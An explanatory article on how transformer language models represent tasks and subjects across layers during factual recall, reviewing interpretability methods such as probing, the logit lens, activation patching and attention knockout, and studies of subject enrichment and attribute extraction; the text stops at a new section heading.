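# Task and Subject Representations Across the Layers of Transformer Language Models

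## Two kinds of information and how they are traced through the layers

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. Given "The capital of France is", a well-trained model puts most of the probability on "Paris". Two kinds of information go into that prediction. One is the operation the prompt calls for, here giving a country's capital. The other is what the model learned about France during training. Researchers who study factual recall write the fact that Paris is the capital of France as a triple of subject, relation and attribute (France, capital, Paris). The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model must supply the attribute.

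Experiments since 2023 mostly suggest that a network prepares the operation and the facts about the subject largely separately and combines them later, rather than storing "Paris" under the single key "capital of France". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gave an influential account of how this happens in GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers). Information about the subject builds up at the subject's last token. The relation travels to the final token of the prompt, where later layers use it to extract the matching attribute from the information at the subject's last token. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) calls roughly this picture "canonical" and adds that newer work has found several mechanisms contributing at once.

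A hidden state is the list of numbers that the network holds for one token at one layer. In a prompt asking for the capital of France, the subject representation is the hidden state, usually at the subject's last token, that holds what the model has retrieved about France. The task representation is the hidden state that makes later layers give a capital rather than, say, a currency. In a factual prompt, it encodes the relation, which here is "capital of".

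Geva and colleagues place the build-up of subject information in the early layers, while Popovič and Färber's summary places it in the middle to late layers. Both can be right, since the build-up continues through most of the network. Models also differ in depth, so the same layer number can be early in one model but not in another. Layer 12 is near the middle of GPT-J but only a quarter of the way up GPT-2 XL.

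### What a task representation does

A task representation is "algorithm-inducing", meaning that it causes later layers to carry out a particular operation, such as finding capitals. The vector does not itself contain the steps of that operation. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, compared such a vector to a function reference in a computer program, a short name that points to code stored elsewhere. In a transformer, the "code" is the weights of the later layers, which are the same for every prompt.

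In their first experiment, Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J many prompts containing examples of words and their opposites, and averaged the hidden state at the last token at layer 12 of 28. Then they added this average to the model's state while it processed a new word with no examples. The model produced the correct opposite 24.3% of the time. The vector was the same for every word while the correct answer changed, so the vector cannot have contained the answers. A refined version worked much better, but its effect fell sharply when they added it in late layers. This suggests that the vector sets off a computation that later layers carry out, since a vector that merely pushed the output towards certain words should still work near the end of the network.

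*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) writes the same idea as a function f(x; θ), where θ is a vector computed from the examples, x is the new input, and f is the computation in the remaining layers. The tasks f can perform depend on what the model has already learned. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested vectors for 12 tasks in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that they worked best on tasks the model already did well without them (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87). We would expect this if the vector selects an ability the model already has instead of adding a new one.

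### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If each word of "The capital of France is" makes one token, the prompt has five positions, with "France" at position 4 and "is" at position 5. The model predicts the next token at the last position, which is position 5 here.

The model turns each token into a vector, 1,600 numbers long in GPT-2 XL, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, or sublayers: an attention sublayer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each of them computes an update and adds it to the vector at every position. If x(l) is the vector at some position after layer l, and a(l) and m(l) are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP sublayers, then

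x(l) = x(l-1) + a(l) + m(l)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. Every sublayer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and that output stays there unless a later sublayer removes it. After the final layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. So information about France can affect the prediction only if it reaches position 5 by the final layer.

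Only attention can bring it there. An attention sublayer consists of several heads working in parallel. For each position i, a head computes a set of weights A(i,j) over the positions j, and these weights add up to one. It then takes the vectors at those positions, multiplies them by a learned matrix W, and adds them up in proportion to the weights:

output of the head at i = Σ over j of A(i,j) · x(j) · W

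The MLP's output at position i, by contrast, depends only on the vector at position i. The MLP can transform the information already at "is" and add facts stored in its weights. Normalisation steps, which rescale the vectors between sublayers, also work on one position at a time. Cutting every attention link from position 5 to position 4, at all layers, would therefore prevent the prediction after "is" from depending on the word "France".

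Models that generate text from left to right also have a causal mask, which sets A(i,j) to zero whenever j comes after i. The word "capital" at position 2 therefore gets no information about France, but "France" comes after "capital of", so attention can bring the relation to it. In "France's capital is", the order is reversed. The architecture allows the model to keep the relation and the subject separate but does not require it. A model could compute "Paris" at the "France" position and pass that answer to later positions, and experiments are needed to find out whether trained models do this.

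### Four tools

Researchers have mainly used four methods to trace the two kinds of information through the layers. The simplest is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a frozen model's hidden states. Popovič and Färber trained linear probes to tell which of five relations a sentence expresses, using the model's state just before it produces the second entity. Guessing would give 20%. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32 layers), probes on the undivided attention state reached 86.8%, and probes on the separate contributions of the heads reached 91.1%. When they kept only what the heads had brought over from the subject's last token, accuracy fell to 64.6%. Much of the evidence about the relation therefore comes from other tokens, but some also comes from the subject's last token, since 64.6% is well above chance.

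A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it, as Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) point out in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*

The logit lens needs no training. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in the post *interpreting GPT*. The model's own unembedding turns the final vector into scores for words, so one can apply it to the vector from any earlier layer and see which words come out on top:

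lens(l) = softmax(unembedding of x(l))

In GPT-2, the lens typically gave nonsense or crude guesses in the first layers and something close to the final prediction by the middle of the network. It also works at positions other than the last. Geva and colleagues applied the same projection to the last token of "Iron Man" at layer 40 of 48 in GPT-2 XL and found "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark" among the top-scoring tokens. This is part of their evidence that facts about a subject collect at its last token.

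The lens can miss information because it reads a middle layer as if that layer encoded words in the same way as the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which the lens yields nothing interpretable before layer 21. The lens is especially likely to miss a task representation, since a state that leads later layers to name a capital need not resemble the name of any capital.

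Activation patching is an intervention and gives evidence about causes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the same model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes a prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in".
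3. In the patched run, it processes the corrupted prompt again, except that at one chosen place the researcher overwrites the state with the one saved from the clean run.

If the third run gives "Paris" where the second gave "Rome", the overwritten state carried something that matters for the answer. To measure how much, Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, LD, which is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". They normalise it as follows:

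score = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose "Paris" leads "Rome" by 4 in the clean run, so LD is 4. In the corrupted run "Rome" leads by 2, so LD is −2. In the patched run "Paris" leads again, by 2.5. The score is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75, which means the patch has moved the model three quarters of the way from the corrupted behaviour to the clean behaviour. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. The score can also fall outside this range, for example below 0 when a patch pushes the model further towards "Rome". One reason to use a difference is that LD stays the same if a patch raises the scores of all city names equally.

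Geva and colleagues introduced the fourth tool, attention knockout, to trace which positions information moves between and in which layers. They chose a position and a range of layers (nine at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J), and set the attention scores from the last position to the chosen one to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. Then they measured the relative change in the probability of the original answer. A fall from 0.50 to 0.20, for example, is a change of (0.20 − 0.50) / 0.50, or −60%. That is about the largest drop they observed when they blocked attention from the last position to the subject, and it occurred in the middle-to-upper layers of both models. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the peak in lower layers.

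This was the original evidence that the relation arrives first, but the result has not fully held in every model. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on three multilingual models in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*. Subject information again mattered most in later layers, but in EuroLLM (42 layers) and mT5 (24 encoder and 24 decoder layers) the non-subject tokens had two peaks of influence, one early and one late. Those tokens carry the relation and also indicate which language the answer should be in. A knockout shows that needed information passed along a route at certain layers, but it does not identify that information, so it cannot determine which of the two was blocked.

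### France and Japan

Patching can identify the content if the two prompts differ in both relation and subject. Take "The capital of France is" as the donor, the prompt that provides a hidden state, and "The currency of Japan is" as the receiver, the prompt whose state the researcher overwrites. Both end in "is". The experiment copies the donor's vector at the last position into the receiver's last position, at one layer, and lets the rest of the run go on normally. All the other positions still hold the receiver's words. Four answers are then of interest:

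| | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Paris | Tokyo |
| Currency | euro | yen |

If the separation holds, the donor's last-position vector at an early layer contains little beyond the word "is", which the receiver also has, so the patch changes almost nothing. Attention in later layers still collects "currency" and "Japan" from the receiver's own tokens, and the model answers "yen".

At a middle layer, the donor's vector contains the relation but not yet the subject. Patching it in prepares the last position to output a capital. Later attention layers still retrieve information about the subject, Japan, from the receiver prompt, so the model outputs "Tokyo". At a late layer, the donor's vector already contains the donor's answer, so the patched model outputs "Paris" whatever the receiver prompt contains.

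"Tokyo" is informative because it is not the answer to either prompt. "Yen" could mean that the patch did nothing, and "Paris" could mean that it copied a finished answer. A patch that only damaged the computation would produce an unrelated word. For the model to output "Tokyo", the donor's vector must carry "capital" without carrying "France" strongly enough to decide the answer, and the later layers must be able to apply that relation to a subject that was not in the donor prompt.

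It helps to predict beforehand what other kinds of model would do, as Li and colleagues do in their own patching work by predicting a "signature" for each candidate algorithm. If a model looked up "capital of France" as one unit, its output would change from "yen" directly to "Paris" as the patch moved up the layers, without giving "Tokyo" in between. The same would happen if the model worked out "Paris" at the "France" position and sent only the result to the last position. If the subject reached the last position before the relation did, patching the middle layers would give "euro", because the patch would bring in France while the receiver still supplied "currency".

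The answer "Tokyo" is consistent with two ways of combining the relation and the subject. The later layers might do something like looking up the capital in what the model has retrieved about Japan. Or the patched state might raise the scores of all capital cities while the receiver's tokens raise the scores of all things Japanese, and "Tokyo" might score highest because it gets both increases. Either way, the model handles the relation and the subject separately.

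Experiments with this design have produced the middle outcome in several models. Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024) reported it for Mistral-7B in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Fierro and colleagues reported it for the multilingual models they studied, and Agarwal (2026) reported it for four models with 28 to 36 layers in *Relation Before Entity*.

### Separate in what sense?

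Some studies that report a separation test whether information about the subject and the relation is at different tokens. Agarwal tested this with pairs of prompts that shared a relation but differed in subject, such as the capitals of France and Japan. In early and middle layers, copying the state at the country's token from one prompt into the other switched the answer to the first prompt's in 90% to 100% of cases, while copying the state at the last position did so in about 2.4%. In late layers, the rates were 2% to 4% for the country's token and 88% to 97% for the last position. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, this shift came at layers 20 to 22. Before the shift, information about the subject was already present at the country's token but had not yet been used for the prediction at the last position.

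Another claim is that, at the same position, the relation takes effect at a lower layer than the subject. Wang and colleagues looked for this at the last position of Mistral-7B-Instruct (32 layers, numbered 0 to 31). They added noise to the subject or the relation in the input, then restored the original hidden states one at a time to see which brought back the correct answer. Restoring the last position at layers 0 to 3 repaired neither kind of damage. At layers 4 to 15 it repaired only damage to the relation, and at layers 16 to 31 it repaired damage to either.

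A gap between layers at the last position reflects when the relation and the subject each start to control the prediction, not the order in which the model processes them. The MLPs may be adding facts at "France" in the same layers where the relation is arriving at "is".

From layer 16 upwards in Mistral, both kinds of information are in the same vector at the same position. If they are still separate there, they must lie in different directions. A vector with thousands of dimensions has room for many independent directions, and Elhage and colleagues noted that attention heads can easily write to subspaces (sets of directions) that do not overlap. For example, if the relation contributes (2, 0) to a vector of two numbers and the subject contributes (0, 3), the sum is (2, 3), and setting the first number to zero erases the relation and leaves the subject whole. If the subject had contributed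 (1, 3) instead, the same operation would have removed part of it too. Separation by direction is therefore a matter of degree, and researchers test it by deleting or adding a direction and checking what else changes.

There is some evidence that transformers organise their states this way in general. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that small transformers, trained on artificial sequences built from several parts, learned to represent those parts in separate subspaces of the residual stream. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) studied larger models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, processing sentences like "the actor will see the chef." They modelled the vector at the full stop as a sum of terms, each tying a word to its grammatical role. This sum accounted for over 60% of the variation in the language models'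 vectors.

Neither result concerns a relation and the subject it applies to. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) is sometimes relevant to the same question, but it separates two ways of inferring a task rather than a relation and its subject. Deleting the subspace for the main training tasks hurt performance on those tasks and had little effect on unfamiliar ones.

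Agarwal's steering test comes closer. Agarwal defined a "relation direction" as the average difference between states for two relations with the same subject, and a "subject direction" as the difference between states for two subjects with the same relation. Each was then added to the model's state. In middle layers, the relation directions produced the intended change in 62% to 77% of cases across the four models, and the subject directions in 1% to 25%. In late layers, the subject directions reached 43% to 95%, but the relation directions still worked in 41% to 76%. Steering can therefore still change the relation after the subject information has arrived. The success rates do not measure the angle between the two sets of directions, so they do not show how much of one set would remain if the other were deleted.

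## How the subject representation is built and the answer read from it

The idea that a model looks up facts at the subject's last token goes back to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published in 2022. According to Anand's blog introduction to the paper, they wanted to find where a model might store a fact so that they could change it without retraining the model. To find it, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching in which the corrupted run contains random noise instead of a different prompt.

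### Damaging the name and repairing it

Take the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which GPT-2 XL and GPT-J complete with "Apple". For the corrupted run, the researcher adds noise to the embeddings of the subject, which are the vectors with which "Beats" and "Music" enter the first layer, and the probability of "Apple" falls. The patched run keeps the noise but restores one state from the clean run, at one token and one layer. The effect of that state is the probability it recovers:

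effect = P(Apple | noise, one state restored) − P(Apple | noise)

If the noise lowers the probability of "Apple" to 0.05 and restoring the state raises it to 0.35, the effect is 0.30. Repeating this for every token and layer and averaging over many facts shows which states can restore the answer.

In GPT-2 XL (48 layers), Meng and colleagues found large effects in two areas of the map. Restoring the last position had a large effect in the upper layers, as expected, since the answer has to be there by the end. Restoring the subject's last token had a large effect much earlier, peaking around layer 15. When they restored the outputs of MLP and attention sublayers separately, the MLPs accounted for most of the effect at the subject's last token. They concluded that MLPs in the early-middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name.

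Causal tracing leaves some doubt about that conclusion because it does not distinguish between two explanations. A restored state at "Music" may bring back "Apple" because it already contains facts about the company, or because it contains an undamaged version of the whole name, from which later layers can retrieve those facts. The method also does not show how the information gets from "Music" to "by". According to later experiments summarised on the Bau Lab web page *Factual Association*, the peak on the map is not always the best place to edit a fact.

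### What collects at the subject's last token

Geva and colleagues traced how information moves from the subject to the prediction. They used prompts from Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset and kept only those the model completed correctly, which left 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J (28 layers). Their results therefore apply to successful recall and provide little evidence about what happens when a model gets a fact wrong.

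Geva and colleagues' attention knockouts suggested that the relation reaches the last position before the subject does, but their further checks complicate this result somewhat. GPT models depend heavily on the first token in the prompt, and blocking attention to it hurts the prediction even when its content is irrelevant. In prompts like the Beats Music one, the first token is part of the subject. When the researchers left the first position unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. The peaks for the relation and the subject still fell in different layers, which supports the same order of arrival, but about a third of the original drop seems to come from the special role of the first token.

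The researchers also narrowed the source down to one token by blocking attention from the last position to every subject token except one. The prediction usually stayed the same when they left only the subject's last token open, but its probability typically fell by 50% to 100% when they left only an earlier one open. This makes sense because the causal mask lets only the last token of a name attend to all the others.

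To find out what the state at that token contains, Geva and colleagues projected it onto the vocabulary, as in the logit lens, and counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring tokens had something to do with the subject. They called the result the attributes rate. For each subject they searched Wikipedia for paragraphs that mention it, split the paragraphs into tokens, and removed common words and short fragments. This left a set of about 1,150 tokens per subject for GPT-2 XL. Then

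attributes rate = (top 50 tokens that are in the subject's set) / 50

With 24 matching tokens, for instance, the rate is 48%. Tokens drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary would score around 2%. At the subject's last token, the rate rose through the layers and came close to 50% in both models. In the middle and upper layers, it was much higher at that token than at the first subject token, the token after the subject, or the last position.

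The projections for the ice hockey player Mark Messier illustrate the rise. At layer 25 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, the top tokens included "Jr", "Era" and "Clarence", which have little to do with Messier. At layer 35 they included "hockey", "NHL", "Rangers" and "Oilers", but also "Islanders" and "Leafs", teams Messier never played for. The attributes rate measures whether words tend to appear near the subject in Wikipedia, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of the top tokens correspond to true facts about the subject.

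### Where the attributes come from

The attributes could come from the embeddings of the name's tokens, the attention sublayers, or the MLPs. For some names, the embeddings already contain a good deal of this information. Geva and colleagues found that the embeddings alone had an average attributes rate of 19.3% in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J when they used the best-scoring token of each name, but only 4.1% and 11.5% when they averaged the embeddings of all its tokens. The attention sublayers, the MLPs, or both must add the rest.

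To find out whether MLPs or attention sublayers add the subject's attributes to its representation, the researchers set the outputs of one or the other to zero at the subject's last token, for ten consecutive layers at a time, and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Removing the early MLP updates cut the rate by about 88% on average, so a rate of 50% would fall to about 6%. Removing attention updates cut it by less than 30%. GPT-J showed a similar pattern. Some of the 88% drop may reflect general damage to the state from removing ten layers of updates. But removing just as many attention updates had a much smaller effect, so general damage is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

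This process is called subject enrichment, and parts of it can also be recognised in the MLP updates. An MLP's output is a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each weighted by that neuron's activation. For "Beats Music", a strongly active neuron in layer 20 of GPT-2 XL added a vector whose top tokens included "Technologies", "Apple", "iPod" and "software". For the composer Leonard Bernstein, a neuron in layer 4 added one with "violin", "opera" and "Orchestra". The researchers found these examples by looking through the updates by hand, so we don't know how typical they are.

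Meng and colleagues emphasised a band of layers around the peak on their map, but Geva and colleagues found that the early MLPs, from the bottom of the network upwards, also contribute. Their account therefore places the storage of facts lower in the network and across more layers than Meng's. They also found that the state at the subject's last token holds many facts that are not needed to complete the prompt, which would be unexpected if the model retrieved only "Apple".

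### How "Apple" reaches the last position

At this point the state at "Music" contains a mixture of associations, and the state at "by" contains the relation. Attribute extraction then retrieves "Apple" from the mixture. Geva and colleagues looked for this step by projecting each attention sublayer's update at the last position onto the vocabulary. They counted an extraction event when the top token matched the model's final prediction.

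At least one such event occurred in an attention sublayer for 68.2% of queries in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J. The events were mostly in the upper layers, where blocking attention to the subject had harmed predictions most. Attention is the main route but not the only one, since the MLPs at the last position produced the answer by the same criterion for 31.3% of queries in GPT-2 XL and 41% in GPT-J.

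Extraction depended on both the subject and the relation. In GPT-2 XL, blocking attention to the subject tokens reduced the extraction rate from 68.2% to 30.2%, and blocking the non-subject tokens, including the last position itself, reduced it to 31.5%. When the last position could attend only to itself and the subject's last token, the rate was 44.4%. In GPT-J, the rate under the same restriction was 34.8%, less than half its normal rate, so other tokens seem to supply a fair amount of the needed information.

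When measured by projection onto the vocabulary, the attention heads raise one attribute above many other candidates, rather than copying a token that already ranks first in the subject representation, such as "Apple" in the state at "Music". Geva and colleagues looked up the correct answer's rank in the subject representation whenever an extraction event occurred, and found an average of about 1,000. In the attention update, its rank was 1 by definition. However, an attribute could rank low in such a projection and still be easy for a later head to use, since the model's intermediate states need not be in the same format as its output.

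The heads also depend on the enriched state. The researchers fed later attention sublayers the subject's state from an earlier point in the network (the embeddings, or layers 1, 5, 10 or 20 of GPT-2 XL), as if enrichment had stopped there. This lowered the extraction rate by up to 50%. Doing the same to the relation tokens mattered less, and one layer did most of the processing they needed. The extraction rate was 0.05 with raw embeddings at the non-subject tokens and 0.59 with states from layer 1. Words like "is owned" seem to need little processing, whereas the subject's state keeps improving for many layers. That would help explain why the relation can reach the last position before the subject does.

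Some of the facts are in the attention heads themselves. A head multiplies the state it attends to by a learned matrix, written W_VO in the paper. Putting the embedding matrix E on both sides turns this into a table over the vocabulary:

G = Eᵀ · W_VO · E

Each row of G corresponds to one token, and the highest values in the row mark the tokens that the head would promote if it attended to the embedding of the row's token. For "iPod", a head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL has "Apple" among its top entries. A head in layer 36 pairs "Korean" with "Seoul" and "Dublin" with "Irish". Geva and colleagues found a head with the right pairing for 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, these pairings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least a tenth of the queries.

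These percentages are rough because they describe a head reading raw token embeddings, while in a real run it reads a state enriched by earlier layers. Still, they suggest that later layers can supply facts themselves as well as pass on what the early layers looked up. For a prompt about the iPod Classic, the early MLPs may add "Apple" to the subject representation, and a head in layer 37 can also produce "Apple" from "iPod" with its own weights. Researchers still disagree on whether extraction as a whole works like a linear map or a sum of partial contributions.

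### How a name becomes one entity

None of this explains how the state at "Music" comes to be about Beats Music. The same problem arises with people, since "Jordan" could follow "Michael" or many other first names, and the model needs the facts about the right person. In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out exactly how the early layers do this.

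Pythia 2.8B, a 32-layer model, had to complete prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball or American football. A first name or surname alone usually doesn't identify the sport, so the model has to combine the two and then recall the sport it memorised for that athlete.

For names of two tokens, the team could strip this part of the model down a great deal without losing much performance:

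1. Attention layers 0 and 1 fetch the embedding of the first name and add it to the state at the surname.
2. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 process the sum.
3. After layer 6, a linear classifier can read the athlete's sport from the state at the surname.

At this point, Nanda and colleagues could delete the MLP in layer 1 and every attention layer from 2 upwards. The five remaining MLPs recalled the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes. They call the result a "multi-token embedding", a vector that represents a whole name the way an ordinary embedding represents a single token. Different directions in it encode different attributes, such as "plays basketball".

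This adds detail to the start of the process that Geva and colleagues described. Attention combines the pieces of the name, and the early MLPs then attach facts to the combined name. It also supports the view that the model builds the subject representation largely independently of the task. Nanda and colleagues report that the early states at an athlete's name depend little on the text before it. The later heads that extract the sport still do so when the prompt is about another attribute, which suggests that some extraction depends little on the relation.

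### Why the lookup resisted explanation

The team's real goal was to explain, neuron by neuron, how the five MLPs turn "Michael" plus "Jordan" into "basketball". They largely gave up after the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work, by which time two fairly simple explanations had failed.

One hypothesis was that individual neurons recognise a combination of names in a single step, receiving "Michael" and "Jordan" as separate signals and combining them through their own activation functions. The team measured how much more each neuron responded to "Michael Jordan" than its responses to names like "Keith Jordan" and "Michael Smith" would suggest. The neurons that fed most directly into the sport classifier already showed this extra response in their inputs, before the activation function. Neurons in earlier layers must therefore have done part of the combining, with later layers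 building on their output.

In the other explanation, the first few MLPs would "hash" each name, turning it into a vector almost unrelated to any other name's, and later MLPs would look up the sport for that vector. If this were strictly true, a classifier trained on the states between hashing and lookup should do no better than chance on athletes it had not seen, since a pure hash contains no information about the sport. Instead, its accuracy improved steadily through layers 2 to 4. Nanda and colleagues think a weaker version of the idea may be partly right, but they found it hard to prove or refute.

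They also argue that the failure should not have been surprising. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball does not help anyone work out that George Brett played baseball. Addition requires intermediate values that researchers can look for in a network, but a list of unrelated facts has none, and nothing in training pushes the network to arrange the list in a way that a person could follow. On this view, "the model looks it up in a table" may be close to the whole explanation. The team suggests that researchers treat the early MLPs as a black box and study how later layers use their output vectors.

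I find the argument plausible for the sports of athletes but less so for facts in general. Many facts follow patterns that a model could exploit, as when a person's name hints at their native language. The experiment also covered only 1,500 athletes, while the five MLPs contain about 50,000 neurons, so many different descriptions could fit the same data, as the team acknowledges. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) instead builds MLPs that store a given set of facts, without starting from a trained network. That can show how an MLP could hold a lookup table, but training may well produce a different arrangement.

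### Which layers does a fact need?

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). They asked which layers have to process the subject for the model to give the right answer, a narrower question than what each layer computes. For each model, they used 2,000 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly.

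Their first test finds the layer after which the model no longer needs to process the subject. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they copied the state at "Angela Merkel" after a given layer into all the higher layers at the same tokens, which kept it fixed. They then looked for the lowest layer at which the model still answered "German". This was layer 4.6 on average in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen, but as late as layer 15 or even 20 for some facts.

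That is far lower than the attributes rate suggests, which was still rising at layer 40 of 48 in GPT-2 XL. Besides coming from different models, the two results measure different things, since the attributes rate shows when the facts become readable as words from the model's vocabulary, and freezing the state shows when later layers can use them. Nanda and colleagues' classifier could read an athlete's sport after layer 6 of 32, which also suggests that the facts are present early. Much of the later rise in the attributes rate may reflect a change in how the state encodes facts it already contains.

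Hochman and colleagues then searched for a minimal path, a set of layers that loses the answer if any one layer is removed. The search uses a second prompt with a different answer, such as "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". It sends Merkel's state through only a few chosen layers and fills the skipped layers with states from the Gates run. If the model still answers "German" instead of switching to "English", it did not need the skipped layers. In the Merkel example, the search could not jump from the embeddings to layer 5, but it could jump to layer 4 and from there to layer 8.

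The ordinary and alternative paths are given below. Hochman and colleagues found the alternative paths in a second search, in which they let the path end higher in the network.

| | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Average last layer, ordinary path | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average length, counting the embeddings as one step | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Ordinary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
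| Facts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average last layer, alternative path | 13.9 | 18.1 |

The best-supported result here is that retrieval takes several layers. A typical fact needed about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen, which agrees with what Nanda and colleagues found in Pythia. This is evidence against any account in which one layer holds the fact that Merkel's mother tongue is German. The paths are non-contiguous for most facts in Qwen but for only a third of those in Llama, where the average path skips less than one layer. The usual path in Llama is roughly the first five or six layers.

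The alternative paths are harder to reconcile with a single early lookup stage. For about four facts in five, the model could also produce the answer from a set of layers that ended much higher up. These paths were longer and skipped more layers (6.5 on average in Llama and 10.4 in Qwen). In about a third of cases, joining the beginning of an ordinary path to the end of an alternative one still gave the right answer. Higher layers can therefore also add facts to a subject's state, but Hochman and colleagues do not know whether the model ever uses them this way without intervention. The depth of the alternative paths also depended on the method. When the skipped layers received an earlier state of Merkel instead of the states from the Gates prompt, the average endpoint moved from layer 13.9 to 17.7 in Llama.

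### A finished state, or several handovers?

Another set of tests by Hochman and colleagues suggests that the finished subject representation is often not enough for the model to answer correctly. The account by Geva and colleagues can give the impression that the model completes this representation and then reads the answer from it in one step. Hochman and colleagues placed the state from the end of the ordinary path into all the higher layers and filled every layer below with states from the other prompt, so that only the finished state carried information about Merkel. The answer was wrong in 44.5% of cases in Llama and 56% in Qwen.

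So the finished state is often not enough. In roughly half of the ordinary paths in Llama, at least one layer had to pass information from the subject to later tokens while enrichment was still going on. About 15% of all paths in the two models needed this at layer 0, probably before any retrieval. I suspect that part of the name moves at that stage, not the answer, but the experiment does not show whether this is right. The finished state still matters, because overwriting it in the layers above the end of the path destroyed the correct answer in more than 99% of cases in both models.

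It is also unclear whether the model first identifies the subject and then retrieves the facts. Hochman and colleagues tested this with Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into a different prompt to see whether the model can put its content into words. The model could write out the subject's full name from a state along the path for only 12.9% of the ordinary paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. This is weak evidence by itself, because a state might identify the subject in a form that Patchscopes cannot reveal. But it agrees with the failure of the hashing explanation in Pythia, where information about the sport was already building up while the layers were supposedly still identifying the athlete.

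The early endpoints are harder to interpret because most prompts put the relation before the subject, as in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". Attention could therefore have brought "mother tongue" to the subject's tokens within the first few layers, and the early layers might then have retrieved "German" specifically instead of a general stock of facts about Merkel. Hochman and colleagues found no strong effect of word order, but they had few prompts with the subject first. The Pythia experiments do not have this problem, because the athlete's name came before "plays the sport of", so the causal mask kept the relation out of the subject's state.

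### What individual neurons add

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) returned to studying individual neurons, which the Google DeepMind team had given up on. Earlier work mostly described a neuron by the inputs that activate it, which often have no clear pattern. Shone and Dunlap looked at what the neuron contributes to the model's output. This is simpler to describe because, as they note in the companion post, *Part 2*, a neuron's activation varies with the prompt but always multiplies the same vector.

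One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32 layers) adds the same word, "John", for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. A list of the texts that activate this neuron would look incoherent, and an automated description based on such texts does not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap tested their interpretations of neurons by switching the neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. Facts were distributed, in that the researchers usually had to change many neurons to make the model get one wrong. But the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap conclude that the model recalls a fact through several paths and that a person can interpret what the neurons along those paths contribute.

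This is consistent with Hochman and colleagues' view that no single place holds a fact, and it makes it less likely that a single early lookup stage is the whole mechanism. The neuron that adds "John" is in layer 28 of 32, well above the layers where the subject's state usually becomes sufficient in a closely related Llama model. Geva and colleagues had already found that MLPs at the last position sometimes produce the answer, and late neurons like this one may be part of the reason.

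It is less clear how far the result overturns the pessimism of the *Fact Finding* posts. Nanda and colleagues wanted to know how the weights connect a particular name to a particular sport. Knowing that a neuron adds "John" does not explain why "the Ripper" activates it, and the model may still have memorised that connection. But the result challenges the expectation that the lookup's intermediate steps would be meaningless to a human reader. If the neurons that contribute to a fact mostly stand for related concepts, researchers can follow much of what the model retrieves on the way to an answer, even without a rule that explains why.

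## How examples and instructions produce a task representation

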